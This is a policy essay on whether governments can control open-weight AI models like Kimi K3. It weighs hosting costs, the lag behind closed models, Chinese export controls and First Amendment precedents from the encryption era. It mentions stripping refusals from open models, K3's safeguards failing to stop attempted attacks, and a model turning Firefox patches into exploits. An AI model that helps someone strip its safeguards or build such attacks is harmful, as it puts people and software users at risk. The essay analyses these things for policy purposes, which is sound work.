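Hyperstack used 32 H100s to run K3, although the published weights would fit in the memory of 19. According to Hyperstack's guide, each chip must take an equal share of K3's 96 attention heads, the parallel units that look back at earlier text, and of its internal width of 7,168 numbers. The largest number that divides both evenly is 32, and the next size down, 16, doesn't provide enough memory. Using 32 chips also left room for the working data.

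The chips cost $64 an hour at Hyperstack's lower "spot" rate, which lets the company take them back if it needs them. At that rate, four hours would cost $256 and a full year about $560,000. The server could handle up to 49 requests at once, so a group could share the cost. The model was answering questions 11 minutes after the engineers started the software. Hyperstack has an interest in making this look easy, but it published the commands and logs from its test.

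Newer chips have more memory, so K3 needs fewer of them. The official minimum is eight of Nvidia's B300s or 16 of its B200s. Lambda, another company that rents out chips, ran K3 on 16 B200s with 32 requests at a time. Each user waited an average of nine seconds for the first token, then got about nine tokens a second, somewhat faster than most people read.

Moonshot AI recommends running K3 on 64 or more accelerators (AI chips), but that recommendation is for serving many people efficiently. Hyperstack ran K3 on half as many older chips, at a price that a small company or a moderately well-funded criminal group could afford. Gupta concludes from the recommendation that almost nobody can realistically run K3 themselves. This is right about ordinary users, who would find it much simpler to pay a company that hosts it. Hosting companies can monitor their customers if they want to, and even someone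 who rents only the chips has a supplier who could ask questions.

When people run a model on their own laptops, no supplier monitors how they use it. A model with 35 billion weights takes up about 18 gigabytes at four bits per weight, which fits in the memory of a good laptop. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026, is that size and uses only about 3 billion weights at a time, so it doesn't need an especially fast processor. It scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's index, about the same as the 144.7 scored by Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's largest model in August 2025. Epoch AI tested the version that Alibaba hosts, and a copy compressed for a laptop may be slightly worse.

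By April 2026, though, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had reached 159.4. A laptop can therefore run a model nearly as capable as a flagship from the previous year, while a model like K3 still needs a data centre. The version of PGP that ran on a home computer, by contrast, was as strong as any.

### How far open models lag

A well-designed cipher can outlast the computers people use to attack it. Even if a machine that could try every 56-bit key in one second doubled in speed every two years, it would need 144 years of improvement to do the same with 128-bit keys. (PGP's public-key half has aged faster, because there are better ways to attack RSA than trying every key. Researchers broke a 512-bit RSA key in 1999, and users have had to move to longer ones.)

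An AI model keeps its abilities, but newer models soon surpass them. For each major open model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as well to when the open model's weights became public. K3 was 95 days behind at release. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. On December 3 it was still the best open model, but it was then 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

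The gap hasn't closed steadily. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind in 2025. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote after K3 appeared that China's lag had shrunk to "something approaching a matter of weeks". Three months is a more defensible figure for K3. Epoch AI put the average lag for the first months of 2026 at four months, and Mozilla estimated 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

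Public tests may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *how far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 tests on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may be tuning their models to the public questions, intentionally or not. Raschka also points out that the closed companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

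In cybersecurity, where governments worry about misuse, the lag is longer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, compared open and closed models on 70 narrow hacking skills. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the institute found recent open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The gap was a little wider on longer exercises. In October, Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* placed GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, six to seven months behind. The two organisations used different tests, so this doesn't mean the gap has grown again.

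For someone with a forbidden request, the practical gap may be smaller than any of these figures. When Moonshot AI tried Claude Fable 5 on its 80 programming tasks, some of which involved cybersecurity, 13 triggered a fallback (a substitute for the model's normal response) and one was refused outright. An open model with its refusals removed could be more useful to a hacker than a stronger model whose safeguards are triggered, even if the open model is several months older.

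### Whether an old model is still a threat to a mandate

The ageing of open-weight models helps a government that wants to control the newest abilities. If only hosted models have those abilities for the first few months, a rule on hosted models covers everyone who uses them during that time. Ageing also gives users a reason to choose hosted models. Someone who kept the 1992 version of PGP could keep sending private messages for years, but a software company that stayed with K3 while its rivals moved to better models might fall behind. Many businesses would accept a shutdown switch to get the stronger product, much as most telephone users accepted that the police could tap their calls.

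A model's ageing offers much less protection when the concern is a particular dangerous ability. In October 2026, Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox. Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox security fixes before the finished update reaches users, and a fix can reveal the hole it repairs. The model turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases. Each attack cost about $1,000 to produce and needed only one click from the victim. GLM-5.3 did this despite being six or seven months behind the best closed models.

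Once users update Firefox, an attack on the old version no longer works on them, and defenders with newer models may find the remaining security holes before attackers do. An old model should therefore become less dangerous for hacking, though more slowly where people neglect updates. Biology may be different. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defences would take years to develop and distribute. If he is right, a model able to give such help would remain dangerous long after better ones appeared. This is a forecast, and he proposes checking it by testing models before release.

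Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year or less. Small models tend to store fewer facts than large ones with similar scores, so dangerous biology knowledge might take longer than programming ability to reach home computers. If the recent pattern holds, a control that covers only hosted models would keep a new ability out of open weights for about three to seven months and off ordinary computers for perhaps a year. The pattern will hold only if developers keep publishing models this close to the frontier.

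## Who publishes frontier weights and who could stop them

Phil Zimmermann needed nobody's permission to publish PGP, and the three programmers behind Nautilus had no employer or investors to consult. All four were trying to defeat a policy. The open-weight models nearest the frontier come from companies, most of them Chinese. These companies seem mainly to want customers, and their governments can pressure them.

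### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and promised to release the weights later that month. Within a day, K3 had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a well-known ranking for frontend (user-interface) coding. No Chinese model had done that before, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

On July 17 China's leader, Xi Jinping, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". China was also about to launch an international body for cooperation on AI. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing's attempt to lead on AI rules would get little attention without impressive models like K3.

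Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote that day that he was surprised China still allowed the open release of such a capable model. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports both his remark and Moonshot's upload of the weights on July 27, a day ahead of schedule.

Chinese officials therefore had eleven days' public notice. Reuters had already reported on July 8 that the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, perhaps by barring public release. Graham Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reasons that since Beijing can certainly stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, it can't have considered K3 an unacceptable risk.

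Moonshot released K3 deliberately, and its government let it, whereas Zimmermann rushed to publish before Congress acted. This difference doesn't matter for an American shutdown mandate, because a downloaded copy of K3 has no shutdown switch.

### The main publishers and their terms

A few companies account for most of the strongest open-weight models in late 2026:

- Moonshot AI followed K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. K3 is free for most uses, but large companies that sell access to models need a separate agreement.
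- Alibaba kept the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 on its own servers. With Qwen 3.8 it went back to publishing the weights of its top models and, like Moonshot, asked outside hosting companies for a share of their revenue.
- DeepSeek has published V4. Its earlier R1 came with the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the model with hardly any conditions.
- Z.ai published GLM-5.2 and then, in October, GLM-5.3. It used the MIT licence for GLM-5 in February.
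- Mistral, a French company, published Mistral Large 3 in December 2025 under Apache 2.0, another permissive licence.
- OpenAI used Apache 2.0 for gpt-oss in August 2025. Amazon's Ergo is now the best American open model, and Nvidia publishes a family of models called Nemotron.

Another American company, Reflection AI, raised $2 billion in October 2025. According to State of AI, which publishes an annual report on the industry, the company presented itself as America's open frontier lab and a Western answer to DeepSeek.

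### Why they give weights away

Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford University, thinks Chinese start-ups release open weights in large part for publicity, which helps them find investors and staff. The start-ups are also short of chips and struggle to serve their users while training the next model. Releasing a model's weights lets other people run it on their own hardware.

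Alibaba has plenty of servers and wants to rent them out, so it benefits if developers get used to Qwen. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares the Chinese strategy to Huawei's sales of telecoms equipment abroad. A company gives away the weights and makes its money on related products and services. There may be a national motive too. Webster notes that Chinese models undercut American ones on price, which would please a government that resents American limits on its chip supply.

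Publishers also say open weights make them or their customers more independent. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter, cites customers' control and freedom from lock-in as reasons for openness. NVIDIA would gain from this because it sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that Meta wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system, as it had depended on Apple's phones.

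None of this amounts to opposing a mandate. Perplexity came closest to Zimmermann's motive with R1 1776, its altered version of DeepSeek's model, which it named after the year of American independence and published specifically to remove a state's censorship. Volunteers who strip the refusals from other models are doing something similar on a small budget. But they all depend on someone else, usually a developer with a business to run, to train the original model.

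### What a government can do to a company

According to Stewart Baker, the NSA worried far more about sizeable companies than about amateurs like Zimmermann. The leading publishers of weights are companies of that kind, with offices, bank accounts and executives who want to avoid trouble.

Beijing has shown that it will use this power in other technology deals. In the spring of 2026 it ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China. The Nation Thailand reports that new rules, in force since July 1, let the authorities unwind foreign transactions that threaten national security, even after completion. Unlike an acquisition, the release of model weights can't be undone once people have downloaded them, so any pressure has to come before publication.

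Companies also change course on their own. Webster thinks Alibaba probably held back its best Qwen 3.6 model for commercial reasons, but the company reversed course within months. Meta did more than any other American firm to popularise open weights but has since grown more cautious, as IAPP's *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models* notes. If Moonshot stopped publishing its models, volunteers could not afford to produce replacements.

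Chinese companies have pushed back a little. According to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*, industry participants reportedly warned regulators that tighter controls would make it harder to compete abroad. American software companies used much the same argument against key escrow, and it worked, but they also had a sympathetic bill moving through Congress and several lawsuits under way. Moonshot and Alibaba have no comparable way to force their government to change course.

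### Xi's two demands

Xi's call for openness was the first of four points in his Shanghai speech. The second, Webster notes, was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". Webster takes the two together as a sign that Beijing hasn't decided how to balance them.

Xi's praise for open source was also less specific than it sounds in English. The phrase dates from a 2017 national plan, before today's language models. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* adds that Chinese has no separate everyday term for open weights, and that the state news agency has used the same phrase about chip designs. So Xi could keep his promise and still stop companies from publishing their best models.

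Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would make him do so, although outsiders often suggest this. Reaching many people in China means using platforms that check identities and monitor what users write, so an AI-assisted campaign would be easy to trace. Webster also mentions that the best models can need millions of dollars in hardware. That point is weaker, since models with slightly older abilities now run on a laptop.

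Cyberattacks are a more likely reason. A joint American and British government analysis rated recent Chinese models well behind the best American ones at hacking, but found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A stronger open model could help criminals or foreign states attack China itself. Webster countered in August that China was already very exposed, and that an attacker needs expertise and computing power as well as a model. Epoch AI's cheap Firefox attacks with GLM-5.3 have since made computing power look like less of an obstacle, though expertise may still be one.

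A third possibility is a demonstration that an open model can help make a biological weapon. Webster thinks Beijing might then respond by requiring companies to filter their training data or teach models to refuse such requests, rather than by banning publication. Of the two, only filtering has much chance of hindering a determined user.

He also suggests that Chinese officials feel safer because their models are behind. If American models are about six months ahead, any unpleasant surprise should happen in America first, and Beijing can then block the Chinese models that are about to reach the same level. This plan is sensible as long as the gap is wide enough. K3 was only about three months behind when its weights came out, so if a danger in the American models took four months to notice, thousands of people could already have downloaded K3 by then.

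### Signs of closing

*The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026) predicted on October 1 that China's most powerful models would not stay freely downloadable. Fifteen days later the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies.

The draft is milder than that sounds. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Anything already public, including K3, would fall outside the controls. The outright bans are narrower. They include the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve national defence, according to the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export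 Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) says the draft would also prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding security holes.

That last restriction could matter a great deal for open weights, because a general-purpose model that is very good at programming is usually also good at finding security holes. A ministry that wanted to stop a release could probably cite that ability as its reason.

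Companies had to start registering some transfers the day the draft came out, although the public could comment on it until November 15. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), citing an account linked to state television, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered by October 22 to release models openly and license them abroad. The same account said companies could keep selling "as usual" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*).

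Registration is a small burden for a company that expects approval, but it gives officials a regular opportunity to refuse. Previously, they had to create that opportunity themselves. Catherine Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing isn't cutting off the supply now but is making clear that it can. The American rules on free encryption software moved in the opposite direction, from licences to simple notification.

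More controls may follow. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that is hawkish on China, the ministry discussed in July simple licences for weaker models and much closer control and monitoring of the strongest. The ministry also considered tougher criminal penalties for distilling Chinese models, which would be hard to enforce against people who hold the weights and can distil in private.

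### What importing countries would lose

In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (2026), Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security treats the draft as a possible turn away from Beijing's long-standing support for open weights. The paper is about AI sovereignty, roughly a country's ability to use AI without a foreign government or company controlling it.

The draft would cover putting a model that contains restricted technology on servers abroad, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs. This makes sense for Beijing because a Chinese company can cut off users of a model it hosts. But it works against foreign banks and ministries, for which the main political attraction of a Chinese model was that nobody in China could switch it off.

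*Let's make China work for us, securely*, an Indian opinion article from July 2026, suggests that a Chinese model running on Indian hardware might be a more sovereign choice for India than Claude or ChatGPT, despite the country's poor relations with China. If an Indian ministry builds its work on Claude or ChatGPT, a company under American jurisdiction processes every query. Running the Chinese model on Indian hardware avoids this. The article appeared a month after an American directive led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide.

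CFG's *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns Europeans that uncritical use of Chinese open-weight models would only replace one dependency with another. The dependency is weaker for a model someone has already downloaded. India could run K3 for as long as it had the chips, whatever Beijing did, but it would have no right to later models. Thorbecke argues that start-ups and research institutions have the most to lose because many of them chose Chinese models as an alternative to Silicon Valley's.

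### Rival governments

One country's restrictions on publishing weights don't bind publishers in another. If Congress required a shutdown switch in every American model, Moonshot could keep publishing models without one. Amazon and Mistral could still publish theirs if the Chinese government stopped Moonshot.

The second case would make a noticeable difference, at least for a while. Existing copies of K3.1 Pro would still work. But if Chinese releases ended and American ones stayed as far behind as they are now, new open models would eventually trail by about 84 days more than they do today, based on Raschka's December figures for K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo. A rule on hosted models would then cover a new ability for nearly three months longer before open models matched it.

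American companies might behave differently if the Chinese competition disappeared. They might feel less need to publish weights, since Reflection AI raised its money partly as an answer to DeepSeek, or they might see a gap in the market to fill.

Americans who favour open weights stress rivalry with other countries. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that domestic rules penalising open models would give other countries the lead in them. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* directly compares open models with open-source cryptography, and asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or merely sends people elsewhere. That is the right question to ask of any national mandate, though sending people elsewhere can still be useful if the alternative is weaker or harder to run.

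The Chinese and US governments can also unintentionally reinforce each other's restrictions. In July, the Trivium China Podcast described Beijing as moving to limit the spread of Chinese models abroad while Washington moved to limit their spread in the United States.

### What joint action would take

Effective joint action would require the United States and China to agree on which abilities are too dangerous to publish and how to test for them. The tests would have to cover models after adversarial fine-tuning, as OpenAI's did with gpt-oss. Each country would then have to stop its own companies from releasing models with those abilities. France or the European Union would have to join because of Mistral, and so would other countries as the cost of training fell.

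That list of countries is shorter than the one key escrow needed. One programmer in Finland could write SSH, but he could not have trained K3. Cheating would also be easier to detect than under most arms agreements, because publishing a model is a public act. The tests are harder to get right. The Wire China article warns that without reliable ways to measure dangerous abilities, a model could pass a badly designed test and spread worldwide.

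In 1997 most foreign governments saw little benefit in encryption that the US government could unlock, and China would have just as little reason to want a shutdown switch that served American policy. But a model that helps people make a virus would threaten both countries, so an agreement not to publish such models seems much more likely than a common rule on shutdown switches. The US-China agreements that AsiaOne has reported so far don't cover weights. The two countries have agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear-weapons decisions, and in September they set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI.

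### Leaks

Weights can also get out when neither a company nor a government wants them to. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, on February 24, 2023. It gave copies only to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to download them on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a file through BitTorrent also pass pieces of it on to others, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Meta sent takedown notices to websites that hosted copies, with little effect on the spread.

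Within weeks of LLaMA's release, a programmer had the smaller versions running on a laptop, and a Stanford team had turned one of them into a chat assistant for less than $600 by training it on answers from an OpenAI model. In July 2023 Meta published Llama 2 openly and allowed most companies to use it commercially.

LLaMA was easy to leak because Meta had sent the files to many outsiders. In January 2024, a compressed copy of an unreleased Mistral model also appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Fewer people can leak weights that never leave a company's own servers, and a file as large as K3 is harder to smuggle out than one that fits on a floppy disk.

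A leak would get around even a joint ban, but it would probably be a poor substitute for regular releases. A leak provides one model and no successors, and large hosting companies would be reluctant to offer a stolen model. A hostile government that stole a frontier model might not publish it, since it would gain more by keeping the model to itself.

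## Whether a government may forbid publication

The Chinese government can stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights with little more than an order. If the U.S. government tried this, it might have to defend itself in court, because the First Amendment to the U.S. Constitution bars it from abridging freedom of speech. In the 1990s, three people used the amendment to challenge the export rules on encryption. The appeals courts did not go as far as the popular summary of the result, "code is speech". No court seems to have decided whether the First Amendment protects publishing model weights.

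### A book and a disk

In February 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department whether he needed its permission to export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with printed code for several ciphers. Within three weeks officials told him that the book was outside their jurisdiction. He then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code. They classified the disk as a munition and rejected both of his appeals, the second in June 1995.

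Karn sued and lost. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia assumed that the code on the disk was speech but upheld the restriction. He used a test from a 1968 case about a man who had burned his draft card. Under that test, the government may restrict speech incidentally if it has an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts no more speech than necessary. Richey accepted that the government wanted to keep foreign intelligence targets from encrypting their messages and that it had no objection to any idea in the code.

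Karn argued that the restriction was pointless because people abroad could already get the same ciphers from the Internet or the book. Richey treated this as a disagreement with the president's foreign policy, which he declined to review. He also thought it rational to treat the disk differently from the book, since Karn had conceded that using the printed code took more time and effort.

In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, and Zimmermann (1995) openly explained the plan in *Author's preface to the book*. He thought the government would find it politically difficult to ban the export of a book that anyone could find in a library, and readers abroad could scan the pages back into a computer. Hortmann (1995), in *new source of PGP sourcecode*, described scanning the book at the University of Bremen. He wrote that the foreword included a warning that the book might not be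 exportable, but international distributors didn't seem to have noticed.

The source code for PGP 5 filled 12 volumes and 6,000 pages. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reported in 1997 that Ståle Schumacher, a Norwegian privacy activist, and others had bought a set and taken it to Norway. More than 70 volunteers spent over 1,000 hours turning it back into a program. Someone had already put a copy on a Dutch server, presumably after exporting it illegally, so the main benefit of the work was a version that people outside the United States could use without worrying about the law.

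Even the legality of exporting source code in print was not completely certain. Pretty Good Privacy, Inc., the company behind PGP 5.0, pointed out in its licence that the export regulations exempted printed source code. But officials had reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan, and IEEE Cipher's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported -- Legally?* noted that it was unclear whether any court had approved exporting code this way.

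A frontier model is too large to publish usefully as a book, as PGP was. With one hexadecimal digit for each four-bit weight and 3,000 digits to a page, Kimi K3 would fill about 930 million pages, or nearly 1.9 million volumes the size of the PGP book.

### Bernstein and the licensing scheme

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle, partly to make a political point. The export rules covered ciphers but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a short scrambled output that is very hard to reverse. Bernstein thought this distinction was absurd because it was easy to build a cipher around a hash function, and Snuffle did so in less than four printed pages of source code. The State Department told him he needed a licence for the code, for a version of it written out in English, and for his academic paper. It dropped the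 requirement for the paper after he sued.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein two to one. Judge Betty Fletcher compared source code to a mathematician's equations. Cryptographers had testified that they used it to explain their ideas precisely to one another. The Snuffle code Bernstein submitted was a good example, since it left out the hash function and could not encrypt anything by itself. The government argued that source code was different from a recipe or a blueprint because it could control a computer directly. Fletcher replied that a computer can't use source code until another program has translated it into object code, the 1s and 0s that the machine runs. In any case, she wrote, speech doesn't lose its protection just because it is also useful.

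The decision also depended on how the licensing worked. A rule that people must get permission before they publish is a prior restraint, which American courts are especially reluctant to allow. The regulations let officials refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, with no more specific guidance. Officials had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the president, who had no deadline. An applicant who was refused could not challenge the decision in court.

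Fletcher's ruling therefore applied only to one licensing scheme and one kind of writing. "We do not hold that all software is expressive," she wrote. "Much of it surely is not." The panel expressed no opinion on object code. Judge Thomas Nelson, who dissented, thought that most people wanted to use encryption code rather than read it, so exporting it was more like exporting a tool. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work.

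The opinion lasted less than five months. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit's order in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice* (1999) withdrew it and granted a rehearing by the full court. After the government loosened the export rules in January 2000, the judges asked both sides whether to send the case back to the trial court, as EFF's *Letter Brief* records, and then sent it back.

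In October 2002 the government told the trial court that it would not enforce several parts of the rules, according to a press release forwarded by McCullagh (2002) in *DOJ says Bernstein encryption case is moot, should be dismissed*. The court later dismissed the case. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, says that the government settled with Bernstein before the full court could rule, which is hard to reconcile with the case still being in court in 2002. He is right, though, that the often-cited 1999 opinion has no legal force.

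### Junger and the ruling that survived

Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed an export licence. He could export the first chapter of his textbook on paper, including the code, but would need a licence to export the same code in electronic form.

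The trial judge ruled against Junger because he thought the code's function outweighed anything it expressed. The Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio and three other states, reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). It compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate, and held that the First Amendment protects it. The judges wrote that the code's function still matters later, when a court weighs the government's reasons for regulating. The government must then show that the harm is real and that the regulation will reduce it "in a direct and material way". National security can outweigh free speech, but the court did not decide whether it did here.

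Junger said in a statement carried by LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* that he settled rather than risk his victory in further proceedings. He called his case the leading one holding that computer programs are speech, which slightly overstates the Sixth Circuit's ruling, because it was about source code. Karn had already let his lawsuit lapse once the January 2000 rules freed public source code. He writes in *The Applied Cryptography Case* that he got everything he wanted "for all practical purposes".

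The three cases left one binding appeals ruling, which covers four states and protects source code but does not settle when the government may restrict it. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, draws a modest lesson from *Bernstein*, that something can be speech even if it is code.

### Published software and the AI diffusion rule

These lawsuits arose because export law treated encryption software differently from other software. As Fletcher's opinion explains, exporters did not normally need a licence for software that was already publicly available. The government denied encryption software this exemption and counted posting it on the Internet as an export, unless the person posting it took precautions against foreign downloads.

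The US government's first export controls for model weights exempted published weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI diffusion rule. It would have required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company would often have needed permission to send such weights privately to a foreign customer, but not to publish them for anyone to download.

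The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, so a company that published a very strong model would free some of its rivals' closed models from control too. This was sensible, because there is little point in guarding a model when foreigners can download a better one. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it.

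Removing the exemption for published weights would not have covered K3, even if an American company had made it, because the model was below the training threshold. Its main training run took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold, on the assumptions used earlier to estimate its cost. But a future administration could lower the threshold and withhold the exemption from weights, as an earlier administration withheld it from encryption. An American publisher who challenged those restrictions would have to persuade a court that weights are speech.

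### Who reads a list of numbers

Rozenshtein thinks the publisher should usually lose. He compares a toy model's source code with its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer can't tell what the weights mean without running the model or analysing them with other software. This is a serious problem for anyone relying on *Bernstein*, where the evidence showed that people write source code for other people to read. Weights are more like object code, on which the Ninth Circuit reserved judgment.

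*Junger* is more helpful to the publisher. The Sixth Circuit protected source code because people use it to exchange information about programming, and AI researchers exchange weights for a similar reason. Rager and colleagues could not have compared compressed and uncompressed copies of R1 1776 if Perplexity had not released the weights. Rozenshtein replies with an example from another legal scholar, Orin Kerr. The best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand somebody the lock, but that doesn't make the lock speech. This answers the claim that anything informative is protected, but it is less convincing when applied to a researcher who publishes a small model's weights with a paper about them, which is close to what Bernstein wanted to do with Snuffle.

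The lawyer Paradis argues in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024) that laws aimed at language models should face strict scrutiny, meaning the government must have a compelling purpose and a rule narrowly designed to achieve it. He regards the weights as data, separate from the algorithms that run the model, and says that in a language model the data represent a body of human writing, which people choose with some care. The Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that compiling other people's speech can itself be protected, even when algorithms help. Paradis does not think it matters that people cannot read weights, since they cannot read the marks on a CD-ROM either.

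The CD comparison is weaker than it looks, because a CD player recovers the song that the musicians recorded, while a language model produces sentences that nobody wrote or chose. Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein emphasize this difference in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, an article to which Paradis was replying. They point out that developers build these models to produce content that the developers themselves don't know or would reject. Paradis accepts that weights don't convey particular ideas the way a sentence does, but finds nothing in existing law that requires them to.

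His argument about editing is better, at least for a model that somebody has given a point of view. He imagines one model trained on Fox News transcripts and another on MSNBC's. Real examples are DeepSeek's R1, with its stock answers about Taiwan, and Perplexity's R1 1776. An American law against publishing models whose answers reflect Beijing's opinions would look very much like censorship. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein would probably agree, since they say courts would be right to strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government.

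If courts accepted the argument about editing, it would threaten some built-in controls more than others. A law that made developers filter virology out of the training data would tell them which writings they could compile, but a law requiring a shutdown switch would not. Filtering could therefore be the hardest built-in control to defend in court, which would be a problem for governments because it is also the most likely to survive release.

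A publisher's motive might help a little. Rozenshtein accepts that someone could distribute weights mainly to express a message, such as opposition to AI regulation, and that the First Amendment would then apply. R1 1776 comes fairly close to such a case. But he thinks the government would still win if it had an important reason unrelated to the message and restricted no more speech than necessary. Someone who published a model specifically to defeat a mandate therefore could not count on publication being legal just because it was a protest.

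### A licence that might survive either way

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should have First Amendment protections either way. This seems prudent, because a government that wrongly assumed weights were not speech could lose its whole licensing system, as nearly happened with encryption.

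Fletcher's opinion in *Bernstein* indicates what such protections could be. Besides clear criteria for refusing a licence, she drew on a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship, which set three conditions:

- The licensing office must decide within a short, fixed time.
- An applicant must be able to get a prompt decision from a judge.
- The government must go to court itself to stop publication, and must prove its case there.

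Judges disagree about whether the last condition applies to every licensing scheme. Thorough testing would be hard to finish within the time limit, since a model may need weeks of hostile fine-tuning before anyone knows what it can do.

The Trump administration seems to have taken a different approach. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a de facto licensing system for AI models under a framework that the administration had not published by mid-October, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered. If officials used unpublished criteria to block a release of weights, and a court treated weights as speech, the publisher could object to the officials' unlimited discretion, much as Bernstein did.

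### If weights are not speech

If courts treated weights as machine parts, Congress could ban their publication or require a licence for it, and would normally need only a rational reason. Research papers and readable source code would keep whatever protection they have now, so the government could stop a company from releasing a model but not from explaining how it had made it. Such a restriction would have achieved very little with encryption, but an explanation of how to make K3 is not much use to someone who can't afford to train it.

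Users might have rights of their own. Rozenshtein notes that the government could not ban the sale of a video game, even if its object code isn't speech, because people have a right to play it. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* argues more broadly that AI outputs are information and that the public has a constitutional right to receive them. Salib, in a law-review article, denies that the outputs are anyone's protected speech, but would give AI systems some of the weaker protection that courts give to tools for speaking, such as loudspeakers.

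Rozenshtein doubts that such rights extend to having the weights, because most people can use a hosted model. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2024, because after the June 2026 directive, anyone who had depended on Fable 5 or Mythos 5 might reasonably have wanted a copy that nobody could switch off.

### If weights are speech

If publishing a model's weights is protected as speech, a ban would be harder to defend but not impossible. In *Universal v Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, considered a program that decrypted DVD films. It agreed that the program's code was speech but upheld an order against posting it on a website, because the law targeted what the program did. This case may be a better precedent for open-weight models than the export cases, since the program's purpose was to remove a built-in control.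 Someone who removes a model's refusals and posts the result would need to explain why a court should be more lenient than the Second Circuit was in *Corley*.

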